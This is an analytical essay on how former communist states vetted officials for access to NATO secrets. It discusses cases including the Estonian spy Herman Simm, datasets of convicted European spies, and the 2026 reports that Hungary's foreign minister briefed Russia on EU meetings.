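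The office then had no permanent director for months. In December the cabinet failed to agree on appointing Jaroslav Ivor, a former chief investigator. According to The Slovak Spectator's *No agreement on NBÚ boss* (2003), one party opposing him suggested that he would probably fail the vetting himself under a planned amendment. By April 2004 a new director, Aurel Ugor, had removed a senior official from Mojzis's time. Mojzis suspected a political motive, which Ugor denied. Slovakia joined NATO on schedule. Slovak commentators had expected the allies to withhold some information rather than block its entry, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

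### Bulgaria's intelligence adviser

Bulgaria's dispute was over General Brigo Asparuhov, whom Prime Minister Simeon Saxe-Coburg, the country's former king, chose in September 2003 to advise him on intelligence and coordinate the services. Asparuhov had spent 27 years in communist state security, then led an intelligence service under democratic governments from 1991 to 1997. He said his work with the Americans and every European service in those later years had been excellent.

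The US ambassador, James Pardew, publicly warned that Asparuhov's appointment could affect Bulgaria's image in the alliance and recommended full consultation with the allies before a final decision. The British ambassador sent the foreign ministry a note of concern. Robertson reportedly told Bulgaria's defence minister that Asparuhov must not see sensitive classified material, and the Bulgarian press listed the Netherlands and Italy among the other objectors, according to Oxford Business Group's *Economic Update* (2010). A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Ankara, *Initial Turkish Response on Appointment of Asparukhov* (2003), reports that American diplomats urged Turkey to ask Bulgaria to reverse the appointment. A Turkish official thought that some in his government might regard a direct approach as meddling.

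On 15 October, after about a month of pressure, Asparuhov announced that he would not serve. The prime minister accepted at once and planned to move him to another position.

It is less clear whether the pressure was fair. Asparuhov's past was publicly known, and he had sat on parliament's committee for foreign policy, defence and security from July 2001 until September 2003, according to the National Assembly of the Republic of Bulgaria's *Brigo Hristoforov Asparuhov*. No one produced evidence that he had leaked anything. However, an intelligence coordinator would have seen far more classified material than a member of parliament, and Bulgaria was about to start receiving NATO's secrets as an ally. Robertson's reported request was narrower than Pardew's, but it amounted to the same thing in practice because an intelligence adviser who cannot read sensitive intelligence can do little of the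 job.

The allies also knew they would soon have less influence. Simon (2003), in *Hearing on NATO Enlargement*, told the US Senate that the experience of 1999 suggested "once in NATO most leverage is lost". He was referring to defence budgets and promised reforms, but the point applies at least as well to appointments.

After Bulgaria joined NATO, its own vetting committee took over some of this work. IWPR's *Bulgarian Top Brass Denied Access to NATO Secrets* describes how, within months, the committee had refused the air force commander, General Dimitur Georgiev, access to NATO secrets. It had already turned down the government's choice for ambassador to NATO and the general meant for a post at the alliance's military headquarters. The committee gave no reasons. Its chair, Tsveta Markova, said that there were many other cases unknown to the public, and that the main issue was disloyalty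 to Bulgaria in the context of its NATO membership.

The chief of the general staff defended Georgiev and suggested that he had lost only top-level access. Markova replied that he had no access at any level. Bulgaria's president, the commander-in-chief, sided with the general. An ally could conclude that Bulgaria had promoted officers who could not pass its own checks, but also that the checks had stopped them despite opposition from the top of the armed forces. The second point seems more important, because a system that never refuses clearance to senior people is probably not examining them.

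Some allies were still suspicious. In 2008 an anonymous senior western European diplomat claimed, without offering proof, that anything NATO had shared with Bulgaria went straight to Moscow.

### Romania and the Baltic states

On 30 April 2002, *The Wall Street Journal* suggested that NATO might be reluctant to share secrets with former members of the Securitate, the communist secret police, who still worked in Romanian intelligence. After Romanian newspapers reprinted the article, the Defence Ministry sent them a statement reminding journalists that life is short and that they should not endanger their health with stressful debates (RFE/RL, 2002). The ministry later described the statement as satire, but the journalists did not find it funny.

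On 13 May the Romanian government published its criteria for access to NATO secrets. They excluded applicants with a proven part in political repression "in collaboration with the Securitate", according to RFE/RL (2002). This rule addressed a moral wrong more than a security risk. It would not exclude an officer who had spied on NATO but never persecuted a Romanian, though other criteria might. It also required proof, much of which was in archives that the Securitate's successor services had long controlled.

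Journalists identified nine former Securitate officers in senior posts in military intelligence. The head of that service, General Gheorghe Rotaru, admitted that at least some of them had worked briefly outside the Defence Ministry. He also announced that about 53,000 military and civilian staff had received clearances over the previous two years, or roughly 100 per working day, but did not disclose how many people had failed. That pace suggests that most clearances involved a check of records rather than a serious investigation.

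In June the former president Emil Constantinescu accused the government of rehiring officers he had dismissed between 1996 and 2000. IWPR's *Romania* reports that his former adviser put the number at about ten senior officers and many more junior ones. The government refused to comment. NATO invited Romania five months later, and the charges did not visibly delay its entry. The threat of exclusion had produced a law and a set of criteria, but no public purge. *Intelligence sector reform in Romania* (2022) similarly concludes that cooperation with Western agencies helped to democratise the Romanian services, within limits.

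The Baltic states had built their intelligence services from scratch and received Western help sooner, but they still had such problems, as the case of Herman Simm in Estonia showed. Lithuania's largest dispute at the time of entry concerned its president, Rolandas Paksas. Two days after the country joined NATO, Lithuania's Constitutional Court found that he had, among other things, let a businessman who had financed his campaign know that the security service was watching him. Parliament removed Paksas on 6 April 2004. The nearest parallel to the Romanian affair came in January 2005, when it emerged that Lithuania's foreign minister and the head of its security service had both been on the KGB's reserve list. Both kept their jobs, because Lithuania was already a NATO member and could decide for itself.

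### A Moscow-trained chairman

In 2008, Hungary's NATO allies had to decide how to deal with its new counter-intelligence chief, Sandor Laborc, who had studied at the KGB's Dzerzhinsky Academy in Moscow from 1983 to 1989. Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsany had made him head of the National Security Office in December 2007. Parliament's national security committee had debated the choice for five hours and failed to approve it, but its vote was not binding.

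In January Laborc also became chairman of the NATO committee in which the members' security service chiefs share and analyse intelligence, because the chair rotated among the members each year and it was Hungary's turn.

*KGB-Trained Hungarian Has NATO Role* (Dempsey, 2008) reports that some delegations said they had not known about the Hungarian appointee's background. One diplomat expected some countries to hold back intelligence. Another, quoted in The New York Sun's *Nato Post For Ex-Spy Trained by KGB*, thought members might withhold highly classified material in some circumstances. But no government objected in public, and the office of Hungarian prime minister Gyurcsany said no ambassador had protested. An eastern European diplomat explained that because NATO works by consensus, anyone who questioned the appointment would have had to take it up with Gyurcsany. A Western diplomat thought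 one call from the US ambassador to NATO would have stopped the appointment.

Pardew had made roughly the same call in Bulgaria, where the case was arguably weaker because Asparuhov had cooperated with Western services for six years and his post was only national. The difference was that Bulgaria still wanted something from the allies in 2003.

Laborc's defenders also had reasonable arguments. Peter Balazs, an economist who supported the government, saw the row as domestic politics and did not think anyone should lose a job over time spent in Moscow twenty years earlier. In the 1980s, a Hungarian officer who wanted a career had few other places to train. The 2008 reports contain no evidence that Laborc passed anything to Russia. But the chairman of such a committee needs the other members to speak freely in front of him, and even mistaken suspicion can prevent that.

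### Exclude, assess or disclose?

States had three main options: exclude people because of where they had served, assess each person individually, or require officials to disclose their past and let others judge it. Most countries combined these policies. The table gives Watts's figures for the results in the main domestic services.

| Country | Formal vetting in 1990 | Former communist officers in the new service |
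|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 66 percent of StB officers passed, then the government decided to remove them all | 14 percent in 1991, later 4 percent |
| Poland | 42 percent passed | Over 90 percent in 1990, 50 percent in 1998 |
| Romania | 4,144 of 15,312 got new jobs | 60 percent in 1990, 36 percent in 1994, 15 percent in 2003 |
| Slovakia, from 1993 | None of its own | Almost all for the first decade |
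| Hungary and Bulgaria | None | Most, with no figures given |

These numbers are unreliable. *Information on ranks and training in the Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI)* reports that in January 1994 the head of the service put its share of former Securitate agents at 17 to 18 percent, about half of Watts's figure for that year. For Slovakia, the analyst in Pisárová's report estimated about 10 percent in 2003. Governments had reasons to understate the share, and their critics had reasons to exaggerate it. The figures also don't measure leaks, which were what the allies cared about.

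Excluding old intelligence officers avoids the need to judge each person's loyalty, which no known test does well. The rule is quick to apply, an ally can check it from outside, and it breaks up networks of old colleagues who might protect one another. It is also easier to explain to people the secret police had persecuted.

Czechoslovakia went furthest in purging old intelligence officers, and by Watts's account it lost its intelligence capability for six or seven years. It could accept this loss only because Western partners had offered security assurances. The purge was still incomplete in mid-2003, when nobody had yet vetted the Czech foreign intelligence office, which Watts describes as staffed entirely by former StB officers. Elsewhere, officers who failed the vetting often moved to interior ministries that did not require it. Dismissed officers could still misuse the information they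 had. IWPR reports that in May 2002 Romanian police arrested a former intelligence officer on suspicion of blackmailing a businessman with stolen files, six months after the service had dismissed him for the same thing.

Individual assessment fits NATO's directive, under which no past career disqualifies anyone automatically, and it lets a state keep a cipher specialist while rejecting a blackmailer. Watts judged that vetting for NATO secrets worked particularly well, because the new authorities had adopted the alliance's procedures and NATO officials monitored them. He gives no figures, but Bulgaria's refusals also suggest that the vetting worked.

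The results of vetting depend heavily on who does it. In Czechoslovakia in 1990, former StB officers held 17 of the 23 seats on the expert panel that advised on which StB officers to keep. When Poland reviewed about 1,000 foreign intelligence officers, it found two or three unsuitable. Files were often missing or held by another country, and Mojzis was still negotiating for access to archives in Prague when his office opened. Vetting also gives the people who do it power over others' careers, and both Slovakia and the Czech Republic saw accusations of corruption around the vetting office.

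When officials disclose their past, blackmailers cannot threaten to expose it, and the state keeps the officials' skills. Under a Romanian scheme that news agencies reported in October 1997, senior officials would declare on taking office whether they had been Securitate informers. They would have to resign if the declaration proved false, but not for having been informers.

A scheme like this works only if someone can catch the people who lie. Virgil Magureanu, the first head of Romania's new domestic service, had hidden his Securitate past to get the post, according to Watts, and the press exposed it only years later. Estimates of the number of Securitate informers range from 400,000, in a report held by UNHCR, to 700,000, according to the head of the council in charge of the archives. With records that uncertain, many false declarations would have gone undetected. Disclosure also leaves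 the consequences to politicians and voters, who may not mind. Two Hungarian prime ministers, Gyula Horn and Peter Medgyessy, stayed in office after failing their country's vetting. Ristea Priboi, a former Securitate officer, resigned as chairman of the Romanian committee that oversaw foreign intelligence but kept his seat in parliament.

Allies do not always learn what has been disclosed in an officer's home country. The Hungarian media had been reporting on Laborc's training since the autumn of 2007, but some NATO delegations learned of it only after he became chair.

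The evidence favours assessing most officers individually, requiring disclosure, and dismissing those who lie. For a handful of posts, exclusion makes more sense. The head of a vetting office or the chairman of an allied intelligence committee can expose everyone else's secrets, and a state loses very little expertise by keeping a few people out of such jobs. Until the Socialists won the 2002 election, Hungary, for example, barred officials who had served in Moscow for more than a year from rising above head of department.

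## Did vetting keep spies out?

Estonia gave one of those posts to a Russian spy, Herman Simm. He took charge of protecting state secrets at the defence ministry in 2001. From June 2004 to November 2006 he was the country's National Security Authority, an office NATO required Estonia to have, and he leaked secrets while he held it. The people who vetted Simm did not know that he had worked for the KGB, whereas Laborc's past was public.

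### A police chief with a grievance

The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* gives the fullest public account of the case. The Security Police were responsible for vetting Simm and also caught him, so they had reasons to present both pieces of work in a good light.

Simm joined the Soviet militia (the ordinary police) in 1966 and eventually became a colonel. The KGB first contacted him in 1968. He informed for the KGB, largely on his own initiative, from 1985 until its Estonian branch closed in 1991, and helped it watch foreigners visiting Estonia. He then served the newly independent state and became head of its police in December 1994. He lost that job five months later, turned down a much lower post, and joined the defence ministry on 3 August 1995.

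That year Valeri Zentsov, a former KGB officer living in Estonia as a businessman, recruited Simm for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to the Security Police, Simm agreed at once because he resented his treatment and wanted recognition and money. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) reports that Simm claimed the SVR had blackmailed him.

A background investigation should have found his connection to the KGB, but investigators had little chance of finding it unless he told them. The KGB had left no lists of its officers or agents in Estonia, and the law gave the Security Police only ten days for the check. If they refused him a permit, they had to give reasons that he could contest in court.

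The Security Police also argued that Simm was not yet a Russian agent when they checked him. That may be true of the check made when the ministry hired him. But his permit for top secret material dates from 29 November 1995, and by the Security Police's own account he had been collecting documents for the SVR since that summer.

### The man who ran the system

Simm moved to the ministry's state secrets service in 1996. In the years before Estonia joined NATO, he helped build the system that would handle the alliance's documents and travelled abroad to negotiate agreements on protecting classified information. Experts checked the system before accession and found that it met NATO's requirements. They may well have been right, because registries and rules can meet the requirements even if the official in charge is copying documents.

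As National Security Authority, Simm exchanged classified information with NATO and the EU and issued the certificates that gave Estonian officials access to it. His duties included clearances for military and intelligence staff, according to eesti.ca, an Estonian Canadian news site, and the Russians also used him to find potential recruits. He was well placed to do this because someone who handles clearances can learn which officials have debts or something to hide.

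The need-to-know rule should have limited the damage. Simm's job required him to know how the system worked, but not to read intelligence reports on terrorism. But a person who controls a registry can usually open what is in it. Inspections were unlikely to stop him either, because his own office oversaw most of them.

His lifestyle was another warning sign. Lobjakas describes frequent holidays, expensive paintings and about half a dozen properties, and NATO's criteria include unexplained wealth. The Security Police could prove payments of only 1.3 million kroons (about €83,000), or roughly €6,400 a year over thirteen years, which would not have paid for such a life. Either the SVR paid him far more than investigators could prove, or most of his wealth came from elsewhere. A careful financial check would at least have raised the question of where his money came from.

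In 1999 Estonia refused to extend Zentsov's residence permit, and the SVR moved the meetings abroad. Simm's new handler, Sergei Yakovlev, posed as a Portuguese citizen named Antonio Graf. Investigators traced meetings in 15 countries, held during Simm's business trips and holidays. His negotiations with allies gave him good reasons to travel, and a rule on reporting foreign contacts would not have stopped him.

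In November 2006 Simm became an adviser to the ministry. He kept his top secret clearance until 13 May 2008, six weeks after he left the ministry. A strict need-to-know review would have cut off much of his access in 2006 even if nobody suspected him.

### Discovery and damage

According to The Irish Times' *'Catastrophic' situation after Estonian unmasked as spy*, Simm's handler tried to recruit someone in another NATO country, whose report of the approach led investigators to Simm. The Security Police did not describe this tip, but they thanked people who had told them about Yakovlev's approaches in Estonia. In either case, the decisive information seems to have come from outside the vetting system.

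The Security Police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008 and kept Simm under surveillance until 19 September, when they arrested him and his wife, Heete. The police found cameras, memory sticks and a computer holding pictures of the documents he had passed on. Simm confessed immediately. On 25 February 2009 a court in Tallinn sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison under a plea agreement and ordered him to pay 20 million kroons (about €1.3 million) in damages. Prosecutors dropped the case against his wife for lack of evidence. Another court granted him parole in December 2019.

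The Security Police published minimum counts of the classified documents he had collected for the SVR.

| Origin | Restricted | Confidential | Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4 | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Foreign states and international organisations | 82 | 247 | 33 | 362 |

Simm collected about fifteen secrets belonging to others for every Estonian one. Nothing on the list was marked top secret, but he also passed on information orally.

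Other figures include over 2,000 pages (Associated Press, 2019) and nearly 3,000 pages (Maclean's, *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians*). The Security Police also counted at least 2,908 documents that were for internal use but not classified as state secrets. Much of the variation probably comes from adding these to the classified documents, or from counting pages instead of documents.

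NATO's damage assessment is still classified, but journalists have seen it. According to Spiegel Online's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy*, it runs to 141 pages and describes Simm as the most damaging spy in the alliance's history. He had access to most of the classified NATO documents that Estonia received, and some of those he passed on dealt with encryption systems. The Atlantic Council's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy “Most Damaging in Alliance History”* (2010) includes further extracts, which say that he also passed on military plans and intelligence on terrorism and counter-espionage.

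Raivo Aeg, the head of the Security Police, was calmer, saying that the damage was partial and that Estonia would not have to rebuild any system from scratch. Officials also told Lobjakas that Simm had not exposed any Western agents. But Spiegel reported that the SVR had praised Simm for naming every known or suspected Russian who spied for NATO. That claim comes from what his handler told him, and a handler has reason to flatter an agent. Spiegel also called Simm a former KGB colonel, whereas the Security Police describe him as a militia colonel who informed for the KGB. The difference matters for vetting because a career as a KGB officer would have been much harder to hide than work as an informant.

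The United States, Britain, France and Germany filter the intelligence they give to NATO as a whole. This precaution limited the damage, because Simm could not pass on what they had never sent to Estonia.

### Spies from older and newer members

Older NATO members have had spies too. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Major Pierre-Henri Bunel, a French officer at NATO headquarters, gave a Yugoslav agent information about planned air strikes. A French military court convicted him in 2001 and sentenced him to five years in prison, three of them suspended. Rainer Rupp, a West German who worked at the same headquarters, had passed NATO papers to East Germany for about twelve years before the Berlin Wall fell.

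The table compares Simm and Bunel with two later cases.

| Spy | Country | Access | Motive | Time undetected | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman Simm | Estonia, in NATO since 2004 | Top secret clearance | Resentment, recognition and money; he claimed blackmail | About 13 years | Reportedly a tip about his handler |
| Pierre-Henri Bunel | France, a founding member | Strike plans at NATO headquarters | He spoke of averting a war, and also of orders from French intelligence | Some months | No reliable public account |
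| Deniss Metsavas | Estonia | State secrets, as an army officer | Blackmail, by his account | Over 10 years | The authorities did not explain it |
| Peyman Kia | Sweden, then outside NATO but in the EU | Security service and military intelligence | Inflated self-image and personal crises, according to one case study | About 10 years | An investigation by the security service |

Metsavas passed secrets to the GRU, Russian military intelligence. In February 2019 a court sentenced him to fifteen and a half years and his father, Pyotr Volin, to six, according to The Moscow Times' *Two Estonians Convicted of Spying for Russia* (2019). Metsavas has said that the Russians trapped him with a false accusation of rape during a visit to Russia. NATO's criteria cover this kind of pressure, but an authority can act on it only if it finds out. An officer who expects reporting blackmail to end his career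 has a strong reason to keep quiet, so authorities should make it possible for officers to report it and keep their jobs.

Metsavas's case also weakens one of the Security Police's arguments about Simm. They reasoned that Simm could not have worked for the SVR for so long under threat, but Metsavas served the GRU for more than ten years, and by his account that service began with a threat.

Peyman Kia and his brother Payam, who acted as the go-between, worked for the GRU. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for gross espionage* (2023) reports that one brother received a life sentence and the other nine years and ten months. Some of the material they passed on came from Peyman Kia's job at the Security Service, which issues Sweden's guidance on vetting. Similarly, Estonia convicted two men who had worked for its Security Police, Aleksei Dressen in 2012 and Vladimir Veitman in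 2013.

Simm, Metsavas and Kia each had access for about a decade or more while they spied. Most clearance rules require at least one renewal in that time, and in Simm's case the later checks found nothing. The cases are too few and too different to support any ranking of old and new members.

Vetting cannot stop spies who never need a clearance. Viacheslav Morozov, a Russian citizen and a professor at Estonia's most prestigious university, spied for Moscow for 14 years, according to *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024). The Bulgarians whom a London court convicted in 2025 had watched critics of the Kremlin and sites linked to NATO, according to *The Russian spy cell operating next door* (Mishcon de Reya, 2025). They worked from flats in Harrow and did not need access to classified documents.

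### Counting convicted spies

*Spies Among Us* (2026), a report by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, contains the largest recent dataset on European espionage. It uses public sources and interviews to study 70 people convicted in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. Nearly half were insiders with authorised access to classified information (Holmgren 2026, *Infiltration av säkerhetskänslig verksamhet*). In Herbig's American study, about two-thirds had a clearance, but that study covered a much longer period and used a different definition.

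Russia was behind 47 of the 70 cases and China was second with six, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. About a third of the spies worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague. The researchers found motives including money, ideology, pressure and discontent at work, but no case in which a foreign service used drug or alcohol abuse for blackmail. This is not a reason to drop such abuse from NATO's criteria, because it can still make an official careless.

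Breached.company, a cybersecurity website, gives figures by country in its summary of the report, and counts 41 people who received money.

| Country | Convicted spies, 2008–2024 |
|---|---|
| Estonia | 19 |
| Germany | 8 |
| North Macedonia | 8 |
| Lithuania | 7 |
| Latvia | 6 |
| Fifteen other countries | 22 |

These figures need some caution. The same summary puts 72.6 percent of the spies in civilian jobs and 16.1 percent in military service, percentages that give whole numbers of people out of 62 but not out of 70. The researchers may have known the occupations of only 62 people, or the summary may have mixed in an older study. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes one such study of 62 people, 42 of whom were convicted between 2010 and 2021.

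The Estonian figure is also oddly low. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), from the Tallinn think tank ICDS, had already counted 20 convictions of Russian spies since 2009. The Swedish count is lower even though it covers five more years and includes every foreign power. The Swedish researchers must have used a narrower definition, unless the summary is wrong.

Even on the lower figure, Estonia has convicted well over a hundred times as many spies per head as Germany. It would be a mistake to conclude that Estonian officials are a hundred times less trustworthy. The number of convictions depends on four things:

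*C* = *N* × *s* × *d* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of people with access, *s* is the share of them who spy, *d* is the chance that the state detects a spy, and *p* is the chance that it publicly convicts a spy it has detected. Vetting is supposed to reduce *s*, but usually only *C*, the number of convictions, is public. Suppose one country has ten spies, catches eight and convicts them all. Another has forty, catches eight, quietly dismisses or expels six and convicts two. The first country has four times as many convictions even though it has a quarter as many spies.

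Fitzwilliam found that the Baltic states and Finland acted boldly against Russian espionage, while other countries were more reticent. Some governments avoid trials because evidence in court could reveal more secrets. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar, says in Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* that many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy in the act. He thinks the known cases are only a small part of the total.

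Even within one country, the number of spies recorded depends on which outcomes are counted. Estonia's security service, now known as KAPO, reported a record 16 Russian agents and collaborators for 2025. *Recruitment begins at the border* (Saar, 2026) lists eight convictions, four expulsions and an extradition to Ukraine among the outcomes. A dataset of Estonian convictions would miss about half of those people.

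No dataset of convictions includes the people whom vetting kept out. Bulgaria's committee refused clearances to several senior officers, and nobody can know whether any of them would have leaked. Others never apply because they expect to fail. Convictions also come long after vetting decisions. Estonia cleared Simm in 1995 and convicted him in 2009, so a spy cleared today might not appear in the figures until the 2040s.

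The growing number of short-term recruits is just as hard to interpret. Holmgren reports a marked rise between 2021 and 2024 in spies whose assignments lasted less than a year, including people hired through social media for single jobs. Russia might well have turned to outsiders if vetting had made officials harder to recruit. But Røseth cites another cause, the expulsion of more than 500 Russian diplomats from European countries, which left fewer officers under diplomatic cover to run agents.

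### Does catching a spy prove weakness?

After Simm's arrest, many in Brussels and other capitals understandably took the case as evidence that new members were unsafe. A Russian agent had run the system meant to protect allied secrets, and the checks had missed him for thirteen years, even though his possessions alone might have prompted questions.

Estonian officials saw the exposure as a success. When Metsavas's arrest became public, Prime Minister Juri Ratas said that Estonia had chosen transparency and that such cases confirmed the strength and maturity of its society (The Moscow Times, 2018). ICDS likewise treats the convictions as evidence that countermeasures can work, and notes that Russian intelligence blunders elsewhere in NATO led to very few convictions. In its *Annual Review 2025–2026*, KAPO attributes its record number of detections to effective prevention and denies that the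 threat has grown.

KAPO may be right, but the number cannot prove it, because a security service can credit detection when arrests rise and deterrence when they fall. Better measures are how long a spy went undetected, how much he could access and who raised the alarm. The Simm case reflects badly on Estonia's vetting by all three. Estonian counter-intelligence performed well after the tip arrived, building a case within months, working openly with the allies and obtaining a conviction.

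Some recent cases have been much shorter. An Estonian citizen named Dmitriev had helped the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for only two months when KAPO detained him, according to UNITED24 Media's *Estonian citizen exposed for spying on behalf of Russian intelligence*. That is encouraging, but most of those KAPO caught in 2025 were ordinary people without access to secrets. They are probably easier to catch than a senior official who knows how the checks work, and an official who began spying in 2025 may still be undetected.

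Audits can test vetting even when no spy has been caught. In 2026 the Swedish National Audit Office examined how three agencies, one of which buys equipment for the armed forces, guarded against disloyal staff. Holmgren reports that the office judged their work ineffective overall. Managers rarely held follow-up interviews, and the interviews included too little about private finances, social contacts and exposure to threats.

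## What can allies do when they distrust a member government?

Estonia prosecuted Herman Simm because he had betrayed Estonia as well as its allies. A government has no such motive to prosecute a minister who passes on secrets with its approval. NATO and the EU check how a state protects classified information before it joins, but its voters can change the government afterwards, and new ministers often need no vetting. Hungary joined NATO in 1999 and the EU in 2004, and by 2026 several allied politicians were openly accusing its foreign minister of reporting to Moscow.

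### What the treaties allow

The North Atlantic Treaty contains no procedure for suspending or expelling a member. Article 13 only lets a state leave voluntarily, with a year's notice. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may offer another route. If one state commits a material breach of a treaty, all the others can suspend or end the treaty for that state by unanimous agreement, so one sympathetic ally could block the attempt. The breach must also concern something essential to the treaty's purpose, and the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention secrets. The convention does not formally cover treaties older than itself, including the North Atlantic Treaty, though lawyers regard much of it as custom that binds states anyway.

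Allies would have better grounds for suspending NATO's 1997 agreement on the security of information, because giving an ally's secrets to Russia would plainly violate the agreement's first article. But suspension could also release the offender from its duty to protect the classified documents it already holds.

The EU has no provision for expelling a member, but it can suspend some of a member's rights under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. The procedure protects values such as democracy and the rule of law, so it is doubtful whether leaking would count as a breach. The leaders of all the other members must first agree that the state has seriously and persistently violated those values. The Council can then suspend rights, including the right to vote, by a qualified majority.

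The European Parliament triggered an early stage of Article 7 against Hungary in September 2018, mainly over issues such as the courts and the media. The Council then held hearings for years without reaching a vote. Estonia wanted to take the procedure further after the 2026 accusations, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Suspected leaks to Moscow rattle EU — but Hungary stays at the table*, but Slovakia, which often sided with Hungary on Russia, could have blocked it alone.

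Neither NATO nor the EU requires members to share their secrets. The 1997 NATO agreement protects information once a member has shared it. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member has to supply information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. So although allies have almost no power to remove a government they distrust, each can share less information with it.

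### Warnings about Hungary, 2019 to 2025

The earliest reported warning about Hungary is the least certain. On 24 March 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that in 2019 Lithuania had asked for the Hungarian delegation to be left out of a NATO meeting because it suspected the Hungarians would pass top-level secrets to Moscow. But *Lithuania warned in 2019 that Hungary posed NATO and EU leak risk* (Erling, 2026) also quotes Vytautas Leskevicius, Lithuania's ambassador to NATO from 2015 to 2020, who did not recall any such request. An ambassador would normally know if his country had tried to exclude an ally from a meeting. Lithuania could have raised the matter through its intelligence service instead, but Tusk offered no evidence and NATO would not comment.

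Gabrielius Landsbergis was Lithuania's foreign minister when NATO's leaders met in Vilnius in July 2023. He told the national broadcaster that during preparations for the summit "we tried to not include Hungarian representatives" in some meetings, especially on sensitive subjects. He also said that another NATO member had raised concerns in 2024 about Hungarians passing on what they heard at alliance meetings, but he described these concerns as guesses.

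By April 2025, the investigative news site VSquare had reported that NATO had restricted the intelligence it shared with Hungary. In the account relayed by Odessa Journal's *NATO has restricted intelligence sharing with Hungary*, an unnamed NATO official said allies had set up separate channels that the Hungarians could not use and did not know about. A former European intelligence officer said the problem was Hungary's political leadership, even where allies trusted its senior intelligence officers.

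A later episode supports that distinction. In February 2026 Hungary's counter-intelligence service wanted to expel a Russian named Sushkov, but the government blocked the expulsion to avoid straining relations with Moscow during an election campaign, a government source told VSquare. Hungary expelled him some months later.

### Szijjártó's calls to Lavrov

On the weekend of 21 March 2026, three weeks before Hungary's general election, *The Washington Post* reported that the Hungarian foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, regularly called his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov, during breaks in EU meetings to tell him what ministers had discussed. The newspaper relied on an unnamed European security official. According to Wakulska's *Hungarian minister shared EU confidential information with Russia for years, report claims*, the official said Moscow had effectively been at the table in every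 EU meeting for years.

Szijjártó first called the article fake news. Within two days he said that he did consult countries outside the EU, including Russia, the United States, Turkey and Israel, before and after meetings, and called this perfectly natural. Magyar Nemzet, a daily close to his party, reported his argument that EU ministers take many decisions that affect Hungary's relations with such countries (*Hungary FM*, 2026). Prime Minister Viktor Orbán ordered the justice minister to investigate the "wiretapping" of a member of his government, although the *Post* had not mentioned any wiretapping (Hallam, *EU reacts to 'concerning' report of Hungarian leak to Russia*, 2026).

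Szijjártó's defence has some merit, since diplomats from many EU members brief friendly governments on what happens in Brussels. But much of the discussion in these meetings was about putting pressure on Russia, so briefing Lavrov was closer to telling an opponent about plans against it.

Journalists from five news organisations then published, in two parts, transcripts and audio of calls made between 2023 and 2025. *Kremlin Hotline* (Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues, 2026), the first part, appeared on 31 March. In a call on 30 August 2024, Szijjártó told Lavrov about an argument he had had with Landsbergis at a meeting of EU ministers the day before, over how far European buyers of oil and gas were paying for Russia's missiles. Landsbergis confirmed that the argument took place. In the same call, Lavrov asked about the sister of Alisher Usmanov, a Russian billionaire, and Szijjártó promised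 that Hungary and Slovakia would propose taking her off the EU's sanctions list. The EU removed her seven months later.

In another call, in June 2025, Szijjártó told Russia's deputy energy minister, Pavel Sorokin, that he had got 72 of 128 entities removed from a list, apparently of sanctions targets. He also asked for help identifying harm to Hungary that he could cite against keeping the rest on the list.

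Cieśla and colleagues published the second part on 8 April, four days before the election. During an EU summit on 14 December 2023, Szijjártó stepped out to tell Lavrov how the talks on Ukraine's membership were going and what Hungary planned to do. In July 2024 Lavrov said he was trying to get the text of an EU compromise on Ukraine, and Szijjártó offered to send it through the Hungarian embassy in Moscow.

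*New leaks reveal Szijjártó briefing Russia's Lavrov on key EU summit* (Zsiros, 2026) says that Szijjártó offered Lavrov confidential documents. But a senior EU official told the journalists he was 99 percent certain the document was the framework for the negotiations, which was already public. A Western intelligence official thought Lavrov might have been testing how far Szijjártó would go, while an EU diplomat considered Szijjártó merely a useful idiot. If the document was public, the offer did no damage, but it is still evidence that he would readily have sent something else.

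Cieśla, Gielewska and colleagues (2026) report in *“Sinister” and “Unacceptable”* that Szijjártó did not deny that the calls took place. He blamed foreign secret services for the leak and called his contacts sovereign diplomacy.

### Classified papers and confidential talks

The EU's security rules protect classified information, but what ministers say to one another behind closed doors is often unclassified. The Council's rules of procedure impose a general duty of professional secrecy on its deliberations, but people can attend many of these discussions without a security clearance. Press reports on the affair often don't distinguish between classified information and confidential discussions.

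The calls described above show Szijjártó passing on confidential talks, but none shows him handing over a classified document. The talks may have been more useful to Russia than most documents, because they reveal which governments are wavering and what they want in return.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania asked NATO to exclude Hungary from a meeting in 2019 | Tusk's statement in 2026 | Lithuania's ambassador at the time does not recall it |
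| Lithuania kept Hungarians out of some talks before the 2023 summit | Landsbergis, who was the minister responsible | Hungary's spokesperson did not immediately respond |
| Szijjártó told Lavrov about closed EU meetings | Recordings, one of them confirmed by Landsbergis | "Fake news" at first, then "perfectly natural" |
| He did so at practically every meeting for years | An unnamed official; the recordings cover only some calls | Denied |
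| He offered Lavrov an EU document | A recording | The ministry gave no answer; an EU official believes the text was public |
| Hungary passed classified NATO plans to Russia | Suspicion only | The government rejected the reports of leaks |

### Europe's response and the Hungarian inquiry

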